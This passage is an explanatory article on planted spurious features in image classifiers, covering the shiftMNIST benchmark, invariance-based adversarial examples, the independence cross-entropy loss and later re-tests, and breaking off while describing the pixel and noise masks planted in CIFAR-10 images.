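# Planted spurious features in image classifiers and their failure under distribution shift

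## How a planted feature shows what an image classifier relies on

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rule from labelled examples, so it is not obvious which property of the images the rule depends on. One way to find out is to plant a feature. Researchers alter the training images so that something irrelevant to the task (a coloured pixel, a watermark, a background texture) indicates the class, then scramble or remove that feature after training. If accuracy collapses even though the objects are still visible, the network was relying on the planted feature. This kind of failure is often called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907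 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small involuntary movements of the questioner. When it could not see the questioner, it got 2 of 35 answers right.

### What training rewards

For each image, the network computes a score for every class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training compares these probabilities with the label, the image's correct class, usually using the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the labelled class. The loss is about 2.3 at p = 0.1 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. An optimiser then changes the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training images. This ordinary form of training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

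The cross-entropy loss depends only on p, the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Any feature that raises p lowers the loss, and a single sufficient feature can bring it close to zero. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) identified this as a major reason why networks disregard much of what distinguishes one class from another, because cross-entropy gives them no incentive to account for every class-dependent aspect of the image. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that once a network fits most training images confidently using an incidental feature, the loss on those images flattens out, leaving little signal to push the weights towards the object itself.

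Ordinary testing does not reveal which features a classifier relies on. Standard practice splits the images at random into a training set and a test set, so both come from the same distribution (the test set is then "i.i.d.", independent and identically distributed). A feature that predicts the class in the training set therefore also predicts it in the test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were also smaller. A network could therefore solve the task by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, and all three rules would get a perfect score on an i.i.d. test. The small fully connected network they trained had learned to use position. On images where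 position no longer matched the class, its performance fell to chance level.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They found that networks trained identically except for the random seed could depend on different shortcuts. A high test score rules out predictors that merely memorise the training images, but it does not distinguish among the predictors that remain.

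### Core, spurious and planted features

For one half of their shiftMNIST benchmark, Jacobsen and colleagues laid every handwritten 0 over one kind of texture, every 1 over a second kind, and so on up to 9. The shape of the digit is the core feature, the one meant to define the class. The texture is a spurious feature because it predicts the class in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. It is also a planted feature because an experimenter put it there. Many spurious features arise without an experimenter, such as the grass behind most photographed cows or a website's watermark that recurs on pictures of one class. Many authors call spurious features "shortcuts", and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) treat the two terms as largely synonymous in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.

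Formal definitions of a spurious feature agree less than informal ones. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) splits the image into a core part, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test data, and a spurious part, whose distribution given the label changes. The textured digits fit this definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which during training the spurious feature must carry information about the label that the core feature lacks, and after deployment it must carry none. The texture hardly meets this definition, since a legible digit already determines the label and the texture adds nothing. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition.

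The disagreement is about more than terminology, because if the spurious feature carries extra information, a network has to use it to reach the best possible score on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied strongly on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks reflected medical knowledge that the picture alone might not contain. With textured digits, a network could reach a perfect score using either feature, so its dependence on one of them has to come from the network and its training.

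Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the correct training label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the image). Texture and digit are equally predictive here, but the texture is more available because it covers most of the image, while the digit is a few thin strokes.

### Four tests and how to read them

After training the network on the textured digits, an experimenter can test it on new digits in four ways. The *aligned test* keeps the pairing from training, so a 3 still appears on the texture used for 3s. The *randomised test* picks the texture at random, so the texture does not help predict the class. The *removed test* puts the digit on a plain background, and the *swapped test* always gives it the texture of a different class.

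Suppose that the ten classes are equally common, that every digit is legible and that each random texture is equally likely to be any of the ten kinds. A network that uses only the texture makes no errors on the aligned test. On the randomised test, the texture matches the digit one time in ten, so the error is 90%. On the swapped test, the texture never matches and the error is 100%. When there is no texture, the network's predictions are unrelated to the digit, and about 90% of them are wrong. A network that uses only the digit makes no errors on any of the four tests.

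A network between these extremes relies on the texture for a share *r* of the images and classifies the rest correctly from the digit. On the randomised test, it misclassifies nine tenths of that share, so its error is 0.9*r*.

| Test | Uses only the texture | Uses only the digit | Follows the texture on a share *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Randomised | 90% | 0% | 0.9*r* |
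| Removed | about 90% | 0% | between 0 and about 0.9*r* |
| Swapped | 100% | 0% | *r* |

The share *r* is the randomised error divided by 0.9. An error of 45% gives *r* = 0.5, and the 87.83% that Jacobsen and colleagues measured for one standard network on randomised textures gives an *r* of about 0.98. The divisor is 0.9 for ten classes and 1 − 1/*K* for *K* classes, so with two classes an error of 45% would give *r* = 0.9.

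The formula is correct only if every error comes from the texture, but a network may also misread digits. If it misreads a fraction *e* of the digits on which it does not follow the texture, the error becomes 0.9*r* + (1 − *r*)*e*, and measuring the error is no longer enough to determine *r* and *e*. The swapped test helps because the wrong answers can indicate the cause. If a 3 on the texture of the 7s is classified as "7", that is evidence of reliance on texture, whereas an "8" is more likely to be a misread digit.

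### When a network uses both features

A network can add up evidence from both features rather than using only one for each image. Suppose the digit adds 5 to the logit of its class and the texture adds 3 to the logit of the class it is paired with. On an aligned image, the correct class has a logit of 8 and a probability of 99.7%. On a conflicting image, the correct class has a logit of 5 and the texture's class has a logit of 3. The probability of the correct class drops to 84%, but the network still classifies the image correctly. The randomised error is therefore zero even though the texture affects every output.

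If the weights are reversed, with 3 for the digit and 5 for the texture, the network follows the texture whenever the two disagree. Its error on the randomised test is 90%, the same as for a network that never learned the digits. On a plain background, however, only the digit affects the answer, and the error is zero. A high error on the randomised test therefore shows that the texture decides the answer, but not that the network ignores the digit when there is no texture. The removed test is needed to tell these cases apart. In a real network the balance presumably varies between images, with clearly written digits overriding the texture more often than sloppy ones, which is one way *r* could fall between 0 and 1.

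For this reason some researchers look at the logits as well as the answers. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, also randomise each feature in turn while leaving the other in place. They conclude that a network relies exclusively on one feature only if two conditions hold. Randomising that feature must reduce accuracy to chance (50% in their two-class tasks) and shuffle the logits across the classes, and randomising everything else must leave accuracy and the spread of logits essentially unchanged. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare matched images with and without a visual cue and record how far the score of the predicted class falls. They count the cue as evidence for that class if the fall is large enough, whether or not the predicted label changes.

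One weakness of the removed test is that the edited image may be unlike anything in the training data. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of photographs and ran them through ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Its predictions shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, and were largely unrelated to the original content once a quarter of the image was black. Removing the important patches first or the unimportant ones first made little difference. Retraining the network on images with missing patches reduced the problem. A digit on a plain background might be just as unfamiliar to a network trained only on textured backgrounds. The randomised test is safer because each digit and each texture is familiar and only the combination is new.

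Editing an image can lower a classifier's accuracy even when nothing is missing, so the aligned test is important even though its expected result is unsurprising. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran versions of all four tests on photographs by cutting out the objects and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The least accurate of their ImageNet-trained networks scored 91.0% on the original pictures and 56.1% on objects with random backgrounds. The same network scored only 69.7% when each object received a new background from its own class, so most of the loss of almost 35 points occurred even without misleading backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure reliance as the difference between the two pasted versions, which is 13.6 points for this network.

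### Why planting permits a causal conclusion

Suppose a network trained on ordinary photographs recognises cows on grass but misses cows on beaches. The missing grass may be the reason, but beach pictures may also have harsher light or show the animals from further away, and any of these differences could cause the errors. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) argues more generally that explanations from purely observational data cannot reliably give a feature's effect, because they cannot estimate how changing one factor would alter the others.

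With a planted texture, the experimenter can change the texture of an image and leave the digit alone, so any change in the output is caused by the texture. To measure the texture's effect across a whole test set, the experimenter can assign textures to digits at random. This breaks any link between the texture and the digits' other properties, much as random assignment in a drug trial breaks the link between treatment and the patients' prior health.

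Experimenters can tell whether a network relies on a planted feature only by changing that feature at test time, because the network may not use the correlation they put in the training data. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Given enough of this data, the network learned to ignore colour. When the researchers flipped a bar's colour and kept everything else fixed, the prediction stayed the same. Yet TCAV, an explanation method that works from correlations, gave colour a score of 1.0 for the same network, where 0 would have meant no importance.

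The argument assumes, as Goyal and colleagues state, that one can change a single concept without changing any others. This is easy for a coloured bar. But a busy texture can make a thin digit harder to read, so changing the texture can also change the digit's legibility. The aligned test partly controls for this because it includes the same textures.

### Two meanings of invariance

Researchers in this field use "invariance" in two senses. One is a property of the network's output. Jacobsen and colleagues define a network *F* as invariant to a change Δ*x* of the image *x* if *F*(*x* + Δ*x*) = *F*(*x*). The strict form requires identical logits, while a looser form requires only the same predicted class. For changes of texture, the network above with weights of 5 and 3 meets the looser form but not the strict one. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious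 Correlations*, give a causal version of the requirement, which is that the prediction should be the same whatever value an irrelevant factor had taken, with all else fixed.

Such invariance is often useful, as when an object moves slightly to the left and the network's answer stays the same. It becomes excessive when the change alters the true class. A network that relies only on the background texture gives the same output if someone replaces the 3 in an image with a 7 but keeps the background. Jacobsen and colleagues were referring to this fault.

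The other meaning concerns the relation between a feature and the label. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) assume that the training data come from several environments, which are sets of data collected under different conditions. In their example, 80% of the cows in one environment stand in green pastures, and 90% in another. With digits, the texture of the 3s might indicate a 3 with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, while the shape of a 3 has the same relation to the label in both. An invariant predictor relies on features like shape. For the usual loss functions, this means that the expected label, given the features the predictor uses, is the same in every environment. Researchers test methods for finding such predictors on Colored MNIST, a set of digits with planted colours.

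A predictor can satisfy the condition of Arjovsky and colleagues even though its output changes whenever the texture does. This happens if the predictor uses texture and the texture matches the class 90% of the time in every environment the experimenter has. Two images that differ only in texture are enough to reveal that the output depends on texture, but detecting an unstable relation between texture and class requires data from environments where that relation differs. Neither property alone makes a classifier useful. For example, a classifier that always answers "3" is invariant to texture but also ignores the digit. Veitch and colleagues proved a connection between the two properties under certain assumptions about what causes what. They showed that the predictor with the lowest training risk among those unaffected by the irrelevant factor still has the lowest risk in that group when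 the spurious link between factor and label changes. They add that data without interventions can provide only a necessary test of whether a predictor is unaffected by the factor, not a sufficient one.

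## The shiftMNIST experiment

Researchers had shown that adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to notice, can flip a network's answer. Jacobsen and colleagues argued that networks also have the opposite, less well-known weakness, excessive invariance, in which large changes to the object can leave the answer unchanged. They built the shiftMNIST benchmark to measure this effect and test a remedy. One version of the benchmark has a planted pixel, and the other has planted textures.

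### Two kinds of adversarial example

Let *D*(*x*) be the class that the network assigns to an image *x*, and let *o*(*x*) be the class that a person (the "oracle") would assign. Suppose the network classifies *x* correctly, so that *D*(*x*) = *o*(*x*), and an adversary then turns *x* into a new image *x*\*.

- In a *perturbation-based adversarial example*, the true class stays the same and the answer changes: *o*(*x*\*) = *o*(*x*), but *D*(*x*\*) ≠ *D*(*x*). Most work on such examples also requires the change to be small, with ‖*x*\* − *x*‖ < ε for some measure of distance.
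- In an *invariance-based adversarial example*, the true class changes and the answer stays the same: *o*(*x*\*) ≠ *o*(*x*), but *D*(*x*\*) = *D*(*x*). A stricter version requires identical logits.

The network misclassifies *x*\* in both cases, and the same error can count as either type, depending on which image *x*\* is compared with. Suppose a network answers "3" when it sees a 7 on the texture that accompanied the 3s in training. Compared with a 7 on its usual texture, the image is a perturbation-based adversarial example, because the digit is the same and the network is so sensitive to texture that the new one changes its answer. Compared with a 3 on the same texture, it is an invariance-based one, because the digit is different and the network is too insensitive to digits to change its answer.

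Adversarial training, the usual defence against small perturbations that change a network's answer, can make the network more vulnerable to changes that should alter its answer but don't. It teaches the network to give the same answer everywhere within a distance ε of each training image, but a small change in pixel values can be enough to change what a picture shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that the defence can then force the network to ignore changes that matter to the task. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) likewise concludes that pushing this kind of robustness too far makes a model excessively invariant.

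### Changing the picture while the logits stay fixed

An ordinary classifier reduces thousands of pixel values to a few logits, so many different images must produce the same logits. This is harmless if those images differ only in position or handwriting. Jacobsen and colleagues used an invertible network, whose input can be computed exactly from its output, to generate such images and find out whether they also differ in class.

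The basic step of such a network splits its variables into two halves, *a* and *b*, and replaces *a* with *a* + *g*(*b*), where *g* is a small neural network. The step leaves *b* unchanged, so one can undo it by computing *g*(*b*) again and subtracting it. The next step changes *b* instead. *i-RevNet* (2018) had already shown that a network of this type could match the accuracy of comparable ordinary networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while its input could be recovered exactly from the last convolutional layer. Jacobsen and colleagues extended the invertible part up to the logits.

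An invertible network must have as many outputs as inputs. A 28 × 28 pixel image of a digit has 784 values, so with ten classes there would be 10 logits, written *z*ₛ, and 774 other outputs, written *z*ₙ. The predicted class depends only on *z*ₛ. Jacobsen and colleagues call *z*ₙ the nuisance variables (a more neutral name is "unused variables") because ideally they would hold only information irrelevant to the class, such as slant and stroke width.

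The procedure for altering images takes four steps:

1. Run image A through the network and keep its logits, *z*ₛ(A).
2. Run image B through the network and keep its unused variables, *z*ₙ(B).
3. Put the two together as one output, (*z*ₛ(A), *z*ₙ(B)).
4. Run the network backwards to get the image that produces this output.

The new image has exactly the same logits as A, so the network assigns it the same class with the same confidence. Jacobsen and colleagues call this metameric sampling, after metamers, physically different lights that look the same colour. With ordinary training, the new image can show B's digit, whereas it would show A's digit in B's handwriting if the logits held everything about the class. They found they could change the class content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image in this way without changing the activations the classifier bases its answer on.

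Because the whole network is invertible, its output still contained the information about the object, but the classifier did not use it. This rules out one natural explanation of excessive invariance, that the layers lose this information.

Later methods do not need an invertible network. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) moved a photograph of a goose towards photographs of other classes while a ResNet-50 continued to classify it as a goose with high confidence. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept its high confidence over larger regions between the images than a normally trained one, well beyond the distances it was trained to tolerate. This agrees with the argument about over-optimised robustness. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) search for images that change one layer's representation as much as possible while preserving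 the activation of a chosen unit further on in the network. Their method needs no gradients, so it can also be applied to biological visual systems. They found that adversarial training did not make a network's high-level invariances easier for people to interpret.

These methods all depend on algorithmically constructed images, and one could object that a classifier will seldom receive such images. In shiftMNIST, the test images are legible digits, and the experimenter changes only a planted feature.

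### The two datasets and the errors

In the pixel version, which Jacobsen and colleagues call Binary shiftMNIST, each training image contains a handwritten digit and one added pixel whose location indicates the class. The pixel is absent at test time, which makes this a removed test. It matters that the location encodes the class. *On the Blindspots of Convolutional Networks* (2018) instead encoded the label in the value of one fixed pixel in CIFAR-10 photographs, and a ResNet's performance did not change.

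The texture version pairs each digit class with one type of texture. The textures come from a public collection of photographs, and the test is randomised.

Jacobsen and colleagues compared a ResNet with their invertible network. They trained the invertible network once with ordinary cross-entropy and once with a new loss, independence cross-entropy. Both networks fitted the training images without error under ordinary cross-entropy. The test errors were as follows, with the reliance *r* that the formula error = 0.9*r* implies for the texture version:

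| Network and loss | Error, pixel removed | Error, textures randomised | Implied *r* for texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% | 0.98 |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% | 0.82 |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% | 0.67 |

The formula applies only to the texture column, because nothing points to a wrong class when the pixel is missing. A network that relied on the pixel in training may fall back on the digit for some images and guess on others. The ResNet classified 26.2% of the digits correctly without the pixel, against about 10% for guessing, so it had learned something about digits, though very little for a network trained on tens of thousands of them. Every training image contained a planted pixel, so images without one were unlike any it was trained on, but one missing pixel leaves the digit almost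 intact, and people would not notice much difference.

The values of *r* are upper estimates, since some of the errors may be misread digits. A re-test of the texture version measured the share of answers that match the texture, which would separate misread digits from errors caused by the texture.

The new loss accounts for only part of the reported gains. Jacobsen and colleagues report improvements of about 38 points on the pixel version and about 28 on the texture version, but they compare the invertible network trained with the new loss to a ResNet trained with the old one. Within the invertible network, the new loss lowers the error by 22.4 points on the pixel version and 13.7 on the texture version. The change of architecture accounts for the rest, including about half of the texture gain. The reported pixel gain of 38.33 points also does not match the table of errors, where the difference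 between 73.80 and 34.73 is 39.07.

### Why cross-entropy permits the failure

The argument against cross-entropy uses *mutual information*, *I*(*y*; *z*), which is the amount by which knowing *z* reduces uncertainty about the label *y*. With ten equally common classes, it ranges from zero, when *z* is independent of the label, to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, when *z* determines the label. Minimising cross-entropy amounts to raising a lower bound on *I*(*y*; *z*ₛ), the information about the label in the logits *z*ₛ.

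An invertible network preserves all the information in the image, so *I*(*y*; *x*) = *I*(*y*; *z*ₛ, *z*ₙ). The chain rule of mutual information splits this total in two ways:

*I*(*y*; *x*) = *I*(*y*; *z*ₛ) + *I*(*y*; *z*ₙ | *z*ₛ)

*I*(*y*; *x*) = *I*(*y*; *z*ₙ) + *I*(*y*; *z*ₛ | *z*ₙ)

A term such as *I*(*y*; *z*ₙ | *z*ₛ) is the information that *z*ₙ adds for someone who already knows *z*ₛ.

An invertible network could encode the texture in the logits, *z*ₛ, and the digit in the variables the classifier ignores, *z*ₙ. During training the texture determines the label, so *I*(*y*; *z*ₛ) is 3.32 bits and *I*(*y*; *z*ₙ | *z*ₛ) is zero. Adding the digit to the logits would therefore not lower the cross-entropy. The digit also determines the label, so *I*(*y*; *z*ₙ) is 3.32 bits as well. When the experimenter randomises the textures, the label information in the logits falls to zero, while all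 3.32 bits remain in *z*ₙ.

The argument shows that a network can fully minimize cross-entropy using the texture alone. It does not show that a network will rely on the texture, because a network that encoded the digit in the logits and the texture in the unused variables would minimize the loss equally well. Explaining why networks rely on the texture requires an account of how training proceeds, and other researchers have given several mathematical accounts.

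### A loss that penalises unused class information

The second form of the chain rule suggests a remedy. If *I*(*y*; *z*ₙ) were zero, the unused variables would hold no label information of their own, and *I*(*y*; *z*ₛ | *z*ₙ) would have to make up the full 3.32 bits. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore attach a second classifier, the nuisance classifier, which tries to predict the label from *z*ₙ. For an image with label *y*, the independence cross-entropy loss is

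*L* = −log *p*(*y* | *z*ₛ) + log *q*(*y* | *z*ₙ),

where *p* is the probability that the main classifier gives to the correct label and *q* is the probability that the nuisance classifier gives to it. The nuisance classifier adjusts its weights to increase *L*, which means predicting the label as well as it can. The invertible network adjusts its own weights to decrease *L*, which means helping the main classifier while making the nuisance classifier fail. In practice Jacobsen and colleagues add a maximum-likelihood term on the unused variables, which steadies the training and encourages the two parts of the output to separate.

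The average of log *q*, plus the entropy of the label, is a lower bound on *I*(*y*; *z*ₙ), and a better nuisance classifier gives a tighter bound. But the bound can be small even when the mutual information is large, so if the nuisance classifier fails, the label information may be gone or may be in a form that this classifier cannot decode.

A theorem then describes what happens under distribution shift. Write *I*_D for information under the training distribution and *I*_Adv for information under the shifted one. The theorem has three assumptions:

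- **Empty unused variables:** *I*_D(*y*; *z*ₙ) = 0, so training has removed all label information from them.
- **No new information:** *I*_Adv(*y*; *z*ₙ) ≤ *I*_D(*y*; *z*ₙ), so the shift does not make the unused variables more informative.
- **No synergy:** *I*_Adv(*y*; *z*ₛ | *z*ₙ) ≤ *I*_Adv(*y*; *z*ₛ), so knowing the unused variables does not make the logits more informative about the label.

The conclusion is that *I*_Adv(*y*; *z*ₛ) = *I*_D(*y*; *x*), meaning that after the shift the logits still contain all the label information in the training images.

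In the proof, the first two assumptions give *I*_Adv(*y*; *z*ₙ) = 0, so by the chain rule *I*_Adv(*y*; *x*) = *I*_Adv(*y*; *z*ₛ | *z*ₙ). By the no-synergy assumption, this is at most *I*_Adv(*y*; *z*ₛ). The logits are computed from the image and cannot contain more label information than it does, so *I*_Adv(*y*; *z*ₛ) is at most *I*_Adv(*y*; *x*). The two are therefore equal.

This proves equality with the information in the *shifted* images, *I*_Adv(*y*; *x*), whereas the theorem is stated for the information in the *training* images, *I*_D(*y*; *x*). The two are equal only if the shift leaves the total label information unchanged. That condition holds for shiftMNIST, because a legible digit determines the label with or without its planted feature, but the theorem's conclusion would be false for a shift that blurred the digits.

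### Why large errors remain

With the new loss, the invertible network still misclassified 34.73% of digits without the pixel and 59.99% of digits on random textures. The theorem does not rule out these errors, even if all its assumptions hold, because it concerns the information in all the logits, while the classifier uses only the largest one.

Suppose the texture adds 10 to the logit of the class it came with, and the digit adds 1 to the logit of its own class. On a 7 with the texture of the 3s, the logit for "3" is 10, the logit for "7" is 1 and the other eight are 0. Anyone who looked at all ten logits could recover the digit, so they hold the full 3.32 bits of information about it. But the classifier answers "3", and on random textures its error is 90%. Information in a network's output therefore need not affect its decision. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) gives a real example of a network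 retaining information that its task does not require. It showed animal faces to FaceNet, which was trained only on human faces, and found that information about the animals' appearance survived approximately up to the final layer, whose purpose is to encode human identity.

The pixel result is harder to excuse than the texture result. A random texture can favor the wrong class, so a network that used both the texture and the digit could still misclassify the image. When the pixel is removed, no planted feature favors a wrong class, and even a digit that adds only 1 to the logit of its class would decide the answer. If the new loss had given the digit that much influence, the error on the pixel version should have been close to zero.

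One likely reason for the shortfall is that training left information about the digit in the unused variables. On plain MNIST, after training with the new loss, a classifier trained on these variables had a test error of 27.70%, compared with about 90% for guessing. Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information, implies that the variables still held at least about 1.6 of the 3.32 bits. The theorem's first assumption was therefore false for plain MNIST, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for the harder shiftMNIST data.

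The no-synergy assumption also matters, because without it a network can optimize the independence cross-entropy and still classify by texture. If the textures are numbered from 0 to 9 so that the digit *k* always lies on texture *k* in training, an invertible network could put the texture's number in the logits and store the difference between the digit and the texture number (modulo 10) in the unused variables. This loses no information, since adding the two modulo 10 gives back the digit. In training the difference is always zero, so it gives the nuisance classifier no information about the digit, and the main classifier is always right. Both terms of the independence cross-entropy are then at their best possible values. On random textures, however, the network still predicts the texture's number every time, and its error is 90%.

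This network violates the no-synergy assumption. With random textures, neither the texture number nor the difference alone gives any information about the digit, but together they determine it. If the experimenter instead removes the textures and the network treats every plain background as, say, texture 0, the difference alone determines the digit, which violates the assumption of no new information. We don't know whether trained networks do anything like this. But an experimenter cannot guarantee the assumptions by randomising or removing the planted feature, because they concern how a network divides its information.

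The same example is a problem for a later version of the method. In *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023) replace the invertible network with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. Their representation also has a part *z* for the label and a part *z*ₙ for the rest. They keep the adversarial classifier on *z*ₙ, but train the representation to push that classifier's predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes, because directly maximising its error might make training unstable. They support the method with a lemma that *z* holds all the label information if the two parts together determine the image, *z*ₙ holds no label information, and the two parts are independent.

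On random textures, the network that stores the difference meets all three conditions, because the texture number and the difference are independent. Yet its *z* holds no label information, so the lemma needs a further condition that excludes synergy. The method may still be useful. Jeong and colleagues report that its error on the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs was 19.5%, compared with 26.5% for ordinary cross-entropy. But that benchmark tests noise, fog and similar damage, so the result does not establish that the method overcomes a planted feature.

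### Re-tests and later uses

Shen, Li and Liu (2019), in *Learning to Find Correlated Features by Maximizing Information Flow*, reused the texture version with a small convolutional network. With ordinary training, the network predicted the digit's class for 12.44% of the test images and the texture's class for 95.07%. Its accuracy on digits was close to that of the original, much larger ResNet, and the high rate of texture predictions confirms that its errors came from following the texture.

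To fix this, they add a term to the loss that increases the mutual information between neighbouring layers, so that less of the image is lost. Digit accuracy rose to 54.54%, compared with the 40.01% they quote for the invertible network trained with independence cross-entropy. They argue that networks discard the digit between layers, which is hard to reconcile with the original experiment. The invertible network there discarded nothing and still had an error of 73.71%, so preserving information between layers may help but cannot be sufficient.

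Shen and colleagues also reported that the improved network's answer matched the texture on 40.41% of the images, which helps separate reliance on texture from misread digits. If a network follows the texture on a share *r* of the images, its answer will match the texture on those and, by chance, on a tenth of the others. The texture accuracy is therefore 0.1 + 0.9*r*, which gives *r* ≈ 0.34. If texture had caused all of the 45.46% digit error, *r* would be about 0.51, but the network also misread about 23% of the digits on images where it did not follow the texture. If the invertible network under the new loss also misread many digits, its true reliance on texture was below the 0.67 in the table.

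Shen and colleagues selected models by their accuracy on validation images with random textures, so the selection used the shifted distribution that the test was meant to keep hidden. When they selected for digit accuracy, the test accuracy on digits was 54.54%. When they selected for texture accuracy, the same method scored 31.78% on digits and 69.00% on textures. The choice of selection criterion therefore changed digit accuracy by almost 23 points, more than the 13.7 points that independence cross-entropy gained within the invertible network.

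They argue that a fair network should use texture and digit equally and score around 50% on digit accuracy, because both features fit the training labels equally well and nothing in the training set indicates that the digit is the intended one. (Counting the one image in ten where the two agree, the score would be 55%.) The argument is persuasive for the randomised test, where the features conflict, so a large error there need not be a failure of learning. It does not excuse errors on the removed test, where a network that had learned both features would have no conflict to resolve.

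*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (Wolff and Wolff, 2022) used the pixel version to test whether varied handwriting makes a network less likely to rely on the digits. People write a 7 in many ways, but the planted pixel for the 7s is always in the same place. Wolff and Wolff trained a ResNet-20 on digits with the planted pixel, then tested it on digits alone, the pixel alone, and both together. They repeated this with less and less varied handwriting by keeping only the training digits closest to their class average in another network's internal representation. The six training sets ranged from all of MNIST to the closest 1%, with the remaining images duplicated to replace those removed. Each result is an average over five training runs.

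With the full variety of handwriting, the network failed on digits without the pixel, as in the original experiment. As the handwriting became more uniform, accuracy on digits alone rose and accuracy on the pixel alone fell. Once the training digits came from the closest 5%, the network classified ordinary MNIST test digits with fairly high accuracy. Accuracy with both features present stayed high at every level, so a test on aligned images would not have shown these changes. At intermediate levels, the network did well only when both features were present, which Wolff and Wolff interpret as an entangled representation of the two.

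Every run used plain cross-entropy loss. A network trained with this loss may ignore the digit, but the re-test shows that it does not have to, and that the consistency of the digits can determine whether it does. However, a narrower selection also contains fewer distinct digits, so variety and the amount of data changed together. Wolff and Wolff also misquote the original result. They describe a fall in accuracy from 100% to 13% on the pixel version, but the published error of 73.80% corresponds to an accuracy of 26.2%. An accuracy near 13% matches the texture version, where the ResNet's error was 87.83%.

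On a similar but separately built dataset, a network's accuracy depended heavily on whether background texture always matched class in training. Adachi and Yamaguchi (2022), in *Learning Robust Convolutional Neural Networks with Relevant Feature Focusing via Explanations*, placed MNIST digits on a larger canvas and gave both the digit and its background a photographic texture. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The network classified 31.29% of the digits correctly on random backgrounds when the type of background in the training images always matched the class, and 99.44% when a fifth of the training images had a randomly chosen background.

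That near-perfect score also shows that the textures in the randomised test leave almost all the digits legible to the network, at least in this dataset. The chain-rule argument explains why the network learns to use the digits. If some training images have the wrong texture, the texture no longer determines the label, and cross-entropy can fall further only if the logits also depend on the digit.

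Training the network to focus on the digit helped much less than mixing the backgrounds. Adachi and Yamaguchi used masks of the digit's location to penalise the network whenever a heat map of the regions that influenced its answer extended beyond the digit. With backgrounds that always matched the class, the penalty raised accuracy from 31.29% to 46.68%. Accuracy also depended on the digit's size. In a version with digits at random positions, ordinary training gave 28.45% accuracy when the digit was almost as wide as the 224-pixel canvas and 10.25%, which is chance level, when it was 28 pixels wide. The penalty made no difference at the smaller size.

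## Pixels, noise and patches given to networks and to people

Handwritten digits are simple, and a network might rely more on objects with richer detail, such as animals and vehicles. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, planted features in photographs of such objects to test whether ordinary networks have a built-in preference for shape. People have a strong preference for shape, which psychologists call a shape bias. Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, cite experiments in which people recognised line drawings about as quickly and accurately as full-colour photographs. Psychologists still disagree about whether people are born with this bias or learn it.

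A network could also acquire a shape bias either because shape is the most useful feature in the training images or because the network's design favours it. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image and combines their outputs, layer by layer, into responses to larger patterns, which might give shape an advantage over noise or colour. To test the effect of the design alone, an experimenter needs images in which shape and some other feature both indicate the class.

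### One pixel among 50,176

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and enlarged each one from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels. They then planted one of three features, which they call masks:

- Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The chance that a pixel changes is between 3% and 6% and depends on the class.
- Additive noise adds a random number to the grey value of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The average of these numbers is between −50 and 50 and depends on the class, so the noise darkens some classes and brightens others. Within one image the numbers stay within 4 of the average.
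- The single-pixel mask replaces one of the 50,176 pixels. Its location and colour vary from image to image around averages that depend on the class.

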